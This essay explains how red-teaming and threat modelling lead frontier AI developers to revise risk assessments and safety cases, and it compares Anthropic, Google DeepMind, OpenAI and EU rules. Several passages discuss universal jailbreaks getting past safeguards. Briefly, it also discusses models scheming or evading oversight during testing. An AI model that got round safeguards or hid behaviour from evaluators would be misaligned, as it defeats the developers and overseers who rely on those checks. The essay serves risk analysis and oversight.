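# How red-teaming and threat-model research lead to revised risk assessments for frontier AI

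## What a risk assessment claims and how it goes out of date

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually publish a risk assessment with a major release. The assessment gives the developer's reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from the model are, and normally explains why the company thinks its precautions are good enough. Common subjects include cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons.

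A risk assessment describes a model, its precautions and its likely abusers as the developer understood them on a particular date. It can go out of date because people keep using the model while the company adds features and outsiders look for ways around the restrictions. Red-teaming and threat modelling are the two kinds of research that lead most directly to corrections. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its protections fail, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Threat modelling means writing down who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and what the model adds to each step.

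### Safety cases

The most explicit form of risk assessment is the safety case, which AI developers borrowed from older industries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, follows a Ministry of Defence standard in defining it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective sets what counts as safe enough; the paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers assume at the start that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to prove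 that it is safe.

Safety cases spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules did not push companies to think about safety as a whole. Practitioners mostly believe in them, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and some engineers think they create a false sense of assurance. Safety cases for AI are new and contested. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, wants to rethink the existing sketches using methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

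Most published assessments are looser than a full safety case, but they still contain an argument. When a developer cites a model's low scores on tests for dangerous abilities as a reason to release it, the developer is making an argument from "inability", AISI's term for the claim that a system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk.

### A small example

Suppose a developer claims that its model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could support this with three narrower claims.

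- Capability claim: even with no protections, the model cannot carry a novice through the work in a few answers. The novice would need its help with many questions over several weeks. The evidence is a set of knowledge tests, sessions with expert red-teamers and a trial with human volunteers.
- Safeguard claim: the model's protections block so many of those questions that a novice would fail or give up. The evidence is that a paid red team tried to get the answers and mostly could not.
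- Threat-model claim: a novice working with a known pathogen is the person to worry about, and what this person lacks most is the skill that the tests measured. The evidence is the judgement of biosecurity specialists.

If all three hold, the top claim follows. Each depends on assumptions that may not appear in the published assessment.

The capability claim depends heavily on the word "materially", which implies a comparison. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with the other tools available, and evaluators choose different tools for the comparison. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes human studies that compare AI systems with existing tools such as internet search. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) compares the harm an attacker caused with AI to the harm they would have caused without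 it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two AI models. The developer gave participants either a pre-release version of its model Beam or Kimi K3, under aliases, and measured how much each helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. It concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

That is a lot to conclude from a small sample with one significant outlier, a single pathogen and no laboratory work. Such a trial supports the capability claim only if a written plan is a fair proxy for laboratory work, the volunteers resemble real novices, and the testers drew out everything the model can do. Comparing two AI models also cannot show, by itself, how much either adds beyond what a search engine provides.

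A safeguard is a measure that prevents or detects harmful use. Examples include training models to refuse dangerous requests, banning suspicious accounts, and running classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a trick for getting past these measures. The most serious kind is the universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most questions in a forbidden field and gives its user something close to the unprotected model. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has accounted for the safeguards.

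When a well-motivated red team fails to break a safeguard, AISI counts the failure as "negative evidence". The strength of that evidence depends on the team. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete argument for a hypothetical developer, with several conditions on the red-teaming. The red-teamers must be more competent on average than individual novices, have at least the same resources, and be paid well for succeeding. Their test questions must resemble what a real attacker would ask. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. The developer also cannot argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, because the model is already dangerous without safeguards. The argument therefore depends on the residual risk, which Clymer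 and colleagues propose to express as a number, using the red team's results.

The threat-model claim depends on specific assumptions, but it attracts the least scrutiny because it looks like common sense. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, offers sample wording for developers to adapt. It describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens or toxins. The main assumption, which is stated openly, is that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people. Clymer and colleagues define their novice as a lone individual with less than $30,000.

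*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides a risk scenario into actor, target and vector, and looks for one scenario that fits the capability thresholds of three companies. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. In the scenario that fits best, a novice with basic science training follows published methods for a known agent and threatens a civilian population. But Google DeepMind's wording covers "low to medium resourced actors", which could include people who are not novices. A reassuring result about novices under one company's policy therefore may not hold under another's.

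### How the example fails

In safety engineering, a defeater is a finding that invalidates a step in a safety case. Defeaters for the bioweapon case can come from four sources, and they undermine different parts of it.

A risk assessment can go out of date when the developer changes the product. AISI recommends new tests after significant changes to a released system, such as adding web search, a longer context window, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. A model that taught laboratory work poorly from memory may do better when it can search the literature. The capability claim then rests on tests of a different system. The safeguard claim can also go out of date if the company adds a way to access the model that the classifiers do not cover. Buhl and colleagues would state these limits in the scope of the safety case. Their sketch allows for one year of expected gains from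 better prompting and supporting software, and for a set amount of additional training. Beyond those margins, the developer has to prepare a new case.

Attackers can learn more even if the product doesn't change. A red team is small and works for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues point out that after release, a much larger pool of people can search for weaknesses, and that those who find and share a jailbreak may not intend any harm. Once a universal jailbreak is public, the red team's failure to find one no longer supports the safeguard claim. The capability claim can also go out of date. Outside developers keep releasing software that lets models use tools and work through long tasks, and this can bring out abilities that the original testers missed.

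The threat model may turn out to be wrong or incomplete. It is wrong if laboratory technique is not the main obstacle, because the tests then measured the wrong skill. It is incomplete if it leaves out someone who matters. Anthropic described such a case in September 2026, in a passage reproduced in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*. The company wrote that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. For its current models it "cannot make that same assurance". In the example, the top claim about novices could remain true after such a change but would no longer cover the danger, because the decision to leave experts out depended on a fact about capability that no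 longer held for newer models.

One way to guard against this is to make the completeness of the threat model a separate claim that reviewers can attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does this in its argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of the argument's eight numbered claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

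Sometimes an assessment is already wrong when the company finishes it. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's biological classifiers had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap lasted eleven months and covered 133 million exchanges. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so there was no record that might have drawn attention to the problem.

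A fault like this breaks the safeguard claim, which assumes that the safeguards run wherever people use the model. Few people would think to test such a basic assumption. Red-teaming the public product would not have exposed the fault, since the classifiers were missing somewhere else. The discovery also casts doubt on other claims. Clubic reported that Anthropic saw it as a reason to think similar undiscovered problems are more likely.

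### Patching, revising and changing the rules

A developer that learns of a defeater can repair the safeguard, revise the assessment, or change its policy on what level of risk calls for action. These responses are easy to confuse because one company may do all three in the same month and announce them in the same document.

A patch changes the product, but it may or may not change the judgement of risk. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper adds each newly discovered jailbreak to the training data of its model and classifiers, and updates them every 24 hours. In an extreme case, it restricts access to the model. If outsiders found in a weekend a jailbreak that the red team had missed in a month, a patch would fix the jailbreak, but the developer would still have to account for the red team's results being weaker evidence than it had believed.

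A revised assessment changes the stated judgement of risk, whether or not the product changes. Anthropic made two such changes in its August report. It raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to what Clubic renders as "low but not negligible".

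A change in policy changes the standard that a risk assessment applies. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, and the August report lists recent amendments to that policy separately from the risk assessments. The amendments include updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. The separation matters because a threshold can change without anyone learning anything new about the model. If the developer in the example decided that only help to trained biologists should require stronger safeguards, its model might no longer need them under the policy, even though it would help a novice exactly as much as before.

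In the AISI article *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine a response team dealing with a jailbreak someone has posted on social media. The team goes back to the safety case the company wrote at release and uses it to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient or need improvement.

For the bioweapon case, the team would want to know whether the jailbreak gets past the classifiers as well as the model's own refusals, and how many questions it works for. Under the capability claim, a novice needs many answers over several weeks, so a jailbreak that yields one answer and then stops working doesn't undermine the case, and the team may need only a routine fix. A universal jailbreak makes the safeguard claim false until a patch works, and someone has to find out why the red team missed the method. If they missed it because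 they had too little time or skill, the assessment needs revision even after the patch.

Someone other than the response team must approve that revision. In the AISI scheme, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which here attacks the argument rather than the model, and a decision-maker then accepts the case or sends it back. Buhl, Sett and colleagues propose that the developer name in advance the events that start this process, such as a new jailbreak, and keep the case up to date for as long as the system is in use. The company's threshold for dangerous biological help stays the same unless its leadership decides to change it for other reasons.

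## To 2024: scheduled re-evaluation and the first continuously updated safety cases

Older industries had to decide when to reopen a safety case long before AI companies did. Nuclear operators chose fixed intervals, and engineers working on self-driving cars later tied their safety claims to live measurements. AI developers began with scheduled re-evaluations in 2023, and by the end of 2024 researchers had proposed tying AI safety claims to live measurements too.

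### Reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) describes a comprehensive review of each plant, typically every ten years. A draft of its successor, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, explains why ten years is about right. Over a decade, scientific knowledge and safety standards are likely to change, equipment ages, and small modifications can add up to a problem. If operators waited much longer, they might find important faults late and would lose the direct experience staff gained in the previous review.

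Reviewers judge the plant by today's standards, so a plant that has not changed can still fail. The ten-year review supplements routine checks and special reviews after major events. The IAEA draft also accepts programmes in which a country deals with new safety issues as they arise. Such a programme can achieve the same result if it is thorough enough, and it spares the operator from making a decade's worth of repairs at once.

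A review does little good if nobody reads the document critically. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan. The fire destroyed the plane and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case was only eighteen months old. It had taken nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. Writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, and the report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

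In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looked back on the Nimrod inquiry, which he had led. The original manufacturers wrote the safety case without the engineers and crews at the aircraft's base, very few of whom knew it existed. When the manufacturers handed it over, 40% of the risks still lacked a proper solution, including the one that later destroyed the plane.

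Haddon-Cave listed a dozen failings in military safety cases generally. Many sat on shelves and did not help people keep track of hazards, and auditors tended to check the process and ignore the substance. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted the military to keep one short "Risk Case" for each aircraft throughout its life, with the people who operate and maintain the aircraft helping to write and update it. He intended the new name to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety.

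More frequent updates would probably not have saved the Nimrod. Its safety case was wrong from the start, and reviewers who made the same assumption would probably have confirmed it. The aircraft's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were a better warning, but people had come to treat them as normal. If the safety case had set a limit on leaks, someone would have had a reason to reopen it.

Self-driving cars led engineers to set limits of this kind systematically. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a way to collect possible violations of the claims in a safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) strictly defines an indicator as a measured value that has a threshold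 and bears on a particular claim. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the argument needs updating.

Many useful measurements do not meet this definition. A smooth ride around corners matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. A camera that misses 1% of what it should detect may be good enough if the car's other sensors detect what it misses. The miss rate becomes an indicator only when engineers set a limit and state which claim no longer holds if the rate exceeds it.

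Some violations are visible only across a fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If such incidents happen independently at exactly that rate, a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres has a 63% chance of at least one and about a 0.4% chance of five or more. Five incidents would therefore be a reason to reject the claim, but a single incident would not.

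Collisions are a lagging indicator because the harm has already happened by the time anyone counts it. A rise in the number of pedestrians one sensor misses is a leading indicator that can give engineers time to act.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that a violated indicator threshold counts directly against a safety claim, while a long run of good results supports the claim only indirectly, through periodic reviews or expert judgement. The paper proposes a formula for adjusting confidence while the system runs. Without such a method, a developer can conclude from a year without violations only that no threshold has been crossed yet.

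### The first schedules for AI

AI companies began with the nuclear approach but used much shorter intervals. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better training methods, and is roughly the amount of calculation a developer would have needed to reach the same result without them. The fourfold rule applied even during a training run. The three-month rule was meant to catch progress from fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable without another large training run.

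Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so it designed its tests to flag a model well before the model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute. The buffer had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, which means the tests should flag it at 10. In the worst case, the model passes at just under 10 units and Anthropic next tests it at just under 40. That test flags the model while it is still well short of 60, so training can continue safely while the evaluators work.

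This reasoning depends on ability growing fairly steadily with effective compute. A model that suddenly gained a dangerous skill could pass one test and be far over the limit by the next. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, so a pass might mean only that the testers had not tried hard enough.

Under the policy, if Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already in use, and that the model could pass the tests for dangerous capabilities, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly, then carry out a detailed post-mortem and change the policy. Anthropic expected that, with the buffer, it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model.

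Anthropic planned a separate deadline for jailbreaks in models above the next capability threshold, which it believed it had not yet reached. It would "promptly" fix any newly discovered flaw that could enable a catastrophe, for example within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. If a novice would need six weeks of help from the model to cause the harm, the company would have three weeks to fix the flaw.

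Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It was "aiming" to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported the same intervals. The company also planned "early warning evaluations" to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

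*DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* objected that these intervals were an aim and not a commitment. The post interpreted the framework as calling for a buffer of at least six times in effective compute. If the buffer were exactly six times, then in the example with the danger at 60 units, a model that passed at just under 10 could reach almost 60 before its next test, and any progress from fine-tuning could take it over the limit. Google DeepMind later added a review of models after deployment, and its framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

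### Three days late

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic admitted that in the first year it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It had used the extra days to refine the tests and judged that the delay posed minimal risk.

More importantly, Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that it might have got slightly better performance from the model in some evaluations by using standard techniques, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A test that doesn't bring out everything a model can do understates the danger, even if it is run on time. Anthropic said its results still showed that the models were far enough from the thresholds.

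Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, doubled the interval to six months. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model, new or existing, became "notably more capable" than the last one assessed in full. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure them.

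Anthropic explained in the changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is reasonable, because a hurried test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The delay between assessments matters most for models already in use. If a developer releases a model and does not train it further, the fourfold rule never applies, so a new assessment is triggered only by the schedule. Meanwhile, outsiders keep finding ways to draw more capability from the model.

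In the new policy, Anthropic informally estimated that enhancements made after a model's initial training were worth a factor of three per year, or about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. In the earlier example, a model that had grown from 10 to 40 units since its last test would reach about 53 with three months of such enhancements and about 69 with six. The original buffer could therefore cover a three-month interval but not a six-month one. This is a worst case based on an uncertain estimate, and few models would reach both limits at once, but it shows that Anthropic could not simply double the interval and keep the rest of the scheme.

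Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to specify precisely how large a buffer should be. Instead, testers would informally forecast how much further training and better techniques were likely to improve a model's results before the next round of testing. These forecasts are more flexible than a fixed buffer but harder for outsiders to check.

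The timing also became looser. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one commenter argued that the old rule had set a deadline for finishing evaluations, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take, and that this had presumably caused the three-day overrun. The new rule covered when to start them. The commenter considered this very reasonable, although it meant that Anthropic could no longer quite promise an assessment every six months. Under the policy, testing and the decision that followed should "ideally" take about a month, so seven months could pass between finished assessments without breaking the policy.

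Besides a new round of tests, the 2024 policy required Anthropic's staff to make a compelling case, for each capability threshold, that they had identified the most likely and serious threat models and had not left out one that carried substantial risk. For models that needed stronger safeguards, they also had to commit to revising their account of the threats over time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, would decide whether the evidence was good enough. Approved safeguards would need to be reapproved at least once a year.

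Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. Haddon-Cave had criticised military audits for the same limitation, a complaint he traced to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. A witness there said that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Such a review could easily miss a test that measured the wrong thing, even though it would catch one that ran three days late.

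### Dynamic safety cases

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak the day after a scheduled test, the assessment may stay wrong for months. Buhl and colleagues partly address this with their sketch of a safety case that expires when improvements exceed its margins, though someone still has to notice when that happens.

Engineers had been working on this problem for robots and vehicles. A dynamic safety case is one that a developer keeps checking against new data while the system is in use. Early research described a continuous process for adding new evidence to a safety case. However, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* points out that this research did not explain how to define the monitors, link a violation to the argument, or respond to it.

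*ACCESS* (2024) specifies some of those steps for robots and autonomous systems. Engineers decide which parts of the safety case should respond to live data, and software then checks repeatedly whether those parts still hold. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) adds that the developer must work out how the level of risk has changed and which precautions, if any, can safely be relaxed. The developer then has to change the system and its safety case together, so that the safety case still describes the system in use.

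*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from December 2024, proposed a similar approach for AI models. It describes a management system that helps a developer write a safety case and partly automates its revision, using the kind of indicators that UL 4600 requires. When an indicator changes, the system flags the claims that depend on it for people to review. The paper demonstrated the system on a safety case template for offensive hacking abilities. Because a template has no live users or attackers, the demonstration could show how the system keeps track of an argument, but not whether its indicators would detect a real danger in time.

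In the bioweapon example, the developer would first choose claims that it can measure. The safeguard claim is a good candidate, because the developer can track how long a known universal jailbreak has gone unrepaired. It might set a threshold of 24 hours, the interval at which Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its defences. For the capability claim, it could repeat its knowledge tests whenever a popular new tool for working with models comes out, and set a score above which the claim fails.

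Suppose a jailbreak has been open for three days. The software marks the safeguard claim as false and flags the top claim about novices, which relies on the safeguards. The top claim may still be true, for instance if the jailbreak works for only a few questions, but the developer no longer has an argument for it and needs to check whether it holds.

The software in *ACCESS* reports whether the safety case is still valid but never takes control of the system, so its alerts have to reach someone who can act on them. An AI developer could send the first alert to the engineers who repair its safeguards, but more senior people should decide whether to restrict a model or revise its assessment. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, those people would be the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would share any decision to go ahead with a deployment with the board.

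A badly chosen indicator can be worse than none. During the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers, an indicator with only an upper limit on alerts from the contractors' platforms would have read zero throughout and appeared to support the safeguard claim. A lower limit would have been more useful, because a busy platform that produces no alerts probably has a fault. Anthropic could also have measured the share of conversations that its classifiers screened.

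The most important claims are the hardest to measure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* describes how engineers can convert a target probability into a limit on how often an event occurs. That works for common failures, but the example objective from Buhl and colleagues allows fewer than one catastrophe in ten million years, and nobody can wait that long for data. The indicators therefore have to measure smaller problems, such as unrepaired jailbreaks, and people have to judge how those relate to the catastrophe.

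Attackers also make the statistics harder. The calculation for a fleet of cars assumes that one crash does not make the next more likely. But a person who finds a jailbreak can share it with everyone who has access to the same model, so one success could lead to thousands within hours. A threshold that requires a trend would therefore be dangerous, and a developer might have good reason to treat a single universal jailbreak as a violation.

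Threat models depend even more on human judgement. No sensor can detect that a developer was wrong to worry more about novices than about experts. Intelligence about real attackers or new research on laboratory skills might suggest the mistake, but a specialist has to recognise what that information means for the safety case. People also choose indicators based on the threats they already know about, so a safety case can pass every check it includes and still miss the main hazard, as happened with the Nimrod.

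Anthropic had taken a step towards indicators two months before the December paper appeared. For models that need stronger safeguards, its 2024 policy requires staff to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk remains within the accepted range, and to review the system's performance at reasonable intervals. Possible methods include monitoring responses to jailbreak bounties and analysing past activity. The policy does not set thresholds or connect the evidence to individual claims, so reviewers would have to decide when bad results make the assessment wrong. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July instead has a long section on risk reports, including their timing and external review.

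## 2025: companies and legislators write rules for updating assessments

In February 2025, Google DeepMind promised to keep revising a model's safety case after release. It rewrote that promise twice over the next fourteen months. OpenAI revised its own rules in April 2025, and the European Union and California added legal requirements later that year. The rules differ most in which discoveries require a company to act and in whether outsiders can tell if it has.

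### Google's promise

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, sets out three steps for a model that reaches a "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold. Staff first build safeguards and write a safety case, testing the safeguards and studying likely threats as they go. A corporate governance body then reviews the safety case, and Google releases the model for general use only if that body finds the case adequate. After release, the case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models", and Google "may" also change the safeguards.

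Google adapted these steps from a process that its 2024 framework had required at only one level of protection. In its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind explained that it now thought every critical capability deserved the same thorough treatment.

The clause names the two kinds of research most likely to expose a mistake and treats revision as certain. But Google set no deadline for updates and no minimum amount of red-teaming after release. It required a governance body to approve the original safety case but not the revised one, and did not promise to publish either one.

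The clause also covers only models that have reached a critical level. If Google judges that a model has reached none of these levels, it has no safety case to update and must rely on repeated testing to find any mistake in that judgement. But version 2.0 dropped the 2024 framework's testing intervals, and Google now intended only to test its most powerful models "regularly". It could test more often if rapid progress made its safety buffer seem inadequate.

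*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, named some of the committees responsible for approving response plans. When a model's test results reached an "alert threshold", a warning level set below the critical one, the response plan needed approval from bodies "such as" DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Google could choose among them, but outsiders knew which committees to ask about.

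### From "will" to "may"

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, replaced the clause that committed Google to revising its safety cases. Safety cases and safeguards now "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which normally means watching how a product behaves and how people use it after release. The new version adds a review of material updates by "the appropriate governance function".

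The September version still includes red-teaming and threat modelling, but as part of the assessment before release. In the bioweapon example, if a paid red team found a universal jailbreak six months after the model's release, the February wording would require the developer to update the safety case. Under the September wording, the requirement would depend on whether the red team's work counts as post-market monitoring, a term Google did not define, and on whether someone considers an update necessary.

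If new laboratory research showed that novices mostly fail for some reason other than poor technique, the threat model would be wrong. But the September clause probably wouldn't apply, because the finding wouldn't have come from monitoring a product. Google could consider the research in its yearly update of the framework, which draws on "relevant high-quality research" and can change the thresholds. That would change the company's policy but could leave the safety case of a model already in use unchanged.

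The September version was more specific about when Google assesses new versions of a model. Google assesses a new frontier model for its first external release. It assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, because the reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold. Google stops assessing new versions when it retires the model or releases a more capable one. It may have assumed that its assessment of the more capable model would cover anything the older one could do. That is plausible for capabilities but less so for safeguards, which may differ between the two models.

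Updating risk assessments only for new versions does little about attackers who learn more while the product stays the same. Google tries to anticipate them by testing its models with tools and supporting software that outsiders are likely to build. If outsiders build something better, Google has to notice and decide that it matters.

The review before release became broader. The February rule applied to public releases without significant restrictions. The September rule applies to all external releases of a model that reaches a critical level, and to large-scale use within Google if the model could greatly speed up AI research.

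### More assessments, fewer names

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google kept the word "may" but added that its monitoring includes information about incidents.

Version 3.1 gives more models an assessment that Google could update. It introduces "tracked" capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models that might understand their situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model that reaches a tracked level needs a residual risk assessment, and one that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case. Google promises to repeat the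 assessment periodically for models that might evade oversight, but doesn't give an interval.

Google narrowed its rule for reassessing later versions of a model. In September 2025, a material increase in performance was enough to require a new assessment. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids unnecessary work, since a model that has become better at translation may be no more dangerous. But Google has to judge whether its earlier reasoning still holds before it does the full assessment that would test it. It may run lighter versions of its tests to help decide.

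Google can also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if it finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google changed it for that reason or because the alert had become inconvenient.

Version 3.0 had already removed the names of the councils. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance, in which Google states that it has clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, criticises Google for not explaining who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. These details matter for updates because an engineer who finds a defeater after release may be asking senior staff to restrict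 a product that is already earning money, and a published rule would make the request harder to ignore.

### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, is clearer about who decides. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and recommends safeguards, using a capabilities report on what the model can do and a safeguards report on how well the protections work. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

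According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so the people who decide also run the business, as in Anthropic's 2024 policy. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process.

In the bioweapon example, the capability claim would go in one report and the safeguard claim in the other. Separate reports make it easier to see which part of an assessment is out of date. A new universal jailbreak would undermine only the safeguards report, and a new trial in which novices did much better than expected would undermine only the capabilities report. It is less clear where the threat model belongs, because both reports depend on it.

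Under its framework, OpenAI must reopen a decision when it significantly changes how it offers an existing model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it, and the old reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. It must also conduct a new review when an updated model shows an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Both events result from OpenAI's own actions. For discoveries by outsiders, OpenAI makes a more general commitment to keep reassessing safeguards.

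*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI does not discuss how confident it must be that its safeguards work. That omission also makes it hard to know when new evidence should reopen a decision. If a developer required its safeguards to stop a novice in 99 out of 100 attempts, a red team that succeeded in 10 out of 100 would show that the earlier approval no longer held. Without such a standard, the Safety Advisory Group must judge case by case whether each finding matters.

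The critique adds that red-teaming a model's behaviour cannot provide strong evidence that the model isn't scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). A model that takes catastrophic actions only rarely might take none during testing but some after release. OpenAI has since added safety cases to its process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Europe's model reports

Company policies of this kind began as voluntary documents. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

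The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

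A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives several examples:

- The model's capabilities change materially, perhaps through further training or new tools.
- People begin to use the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs, involving this model or a similar one.
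- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last example covers a case that Google's September clause leaves uncertain. A universal jailbreak or a study of laboratory skills could show that an assessment was inaccurate, even if the developer had not changed the model. The developer still decides whether a finding is material, but must be able to defend that decision to a regulator.

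If the developer plans to change the model, it must finish the update before it releases the change. Otherwise, it must finish within a "reasonable" time of learning that something has undermined its last report. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip a six-month report if the model has not changed since the last report or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

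The Code also requires signatories to monitor their models after release. They can use user feedback, incident reports, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their models. Without such work, a developer might never have reasonable grounds to believe that anything was wrong.

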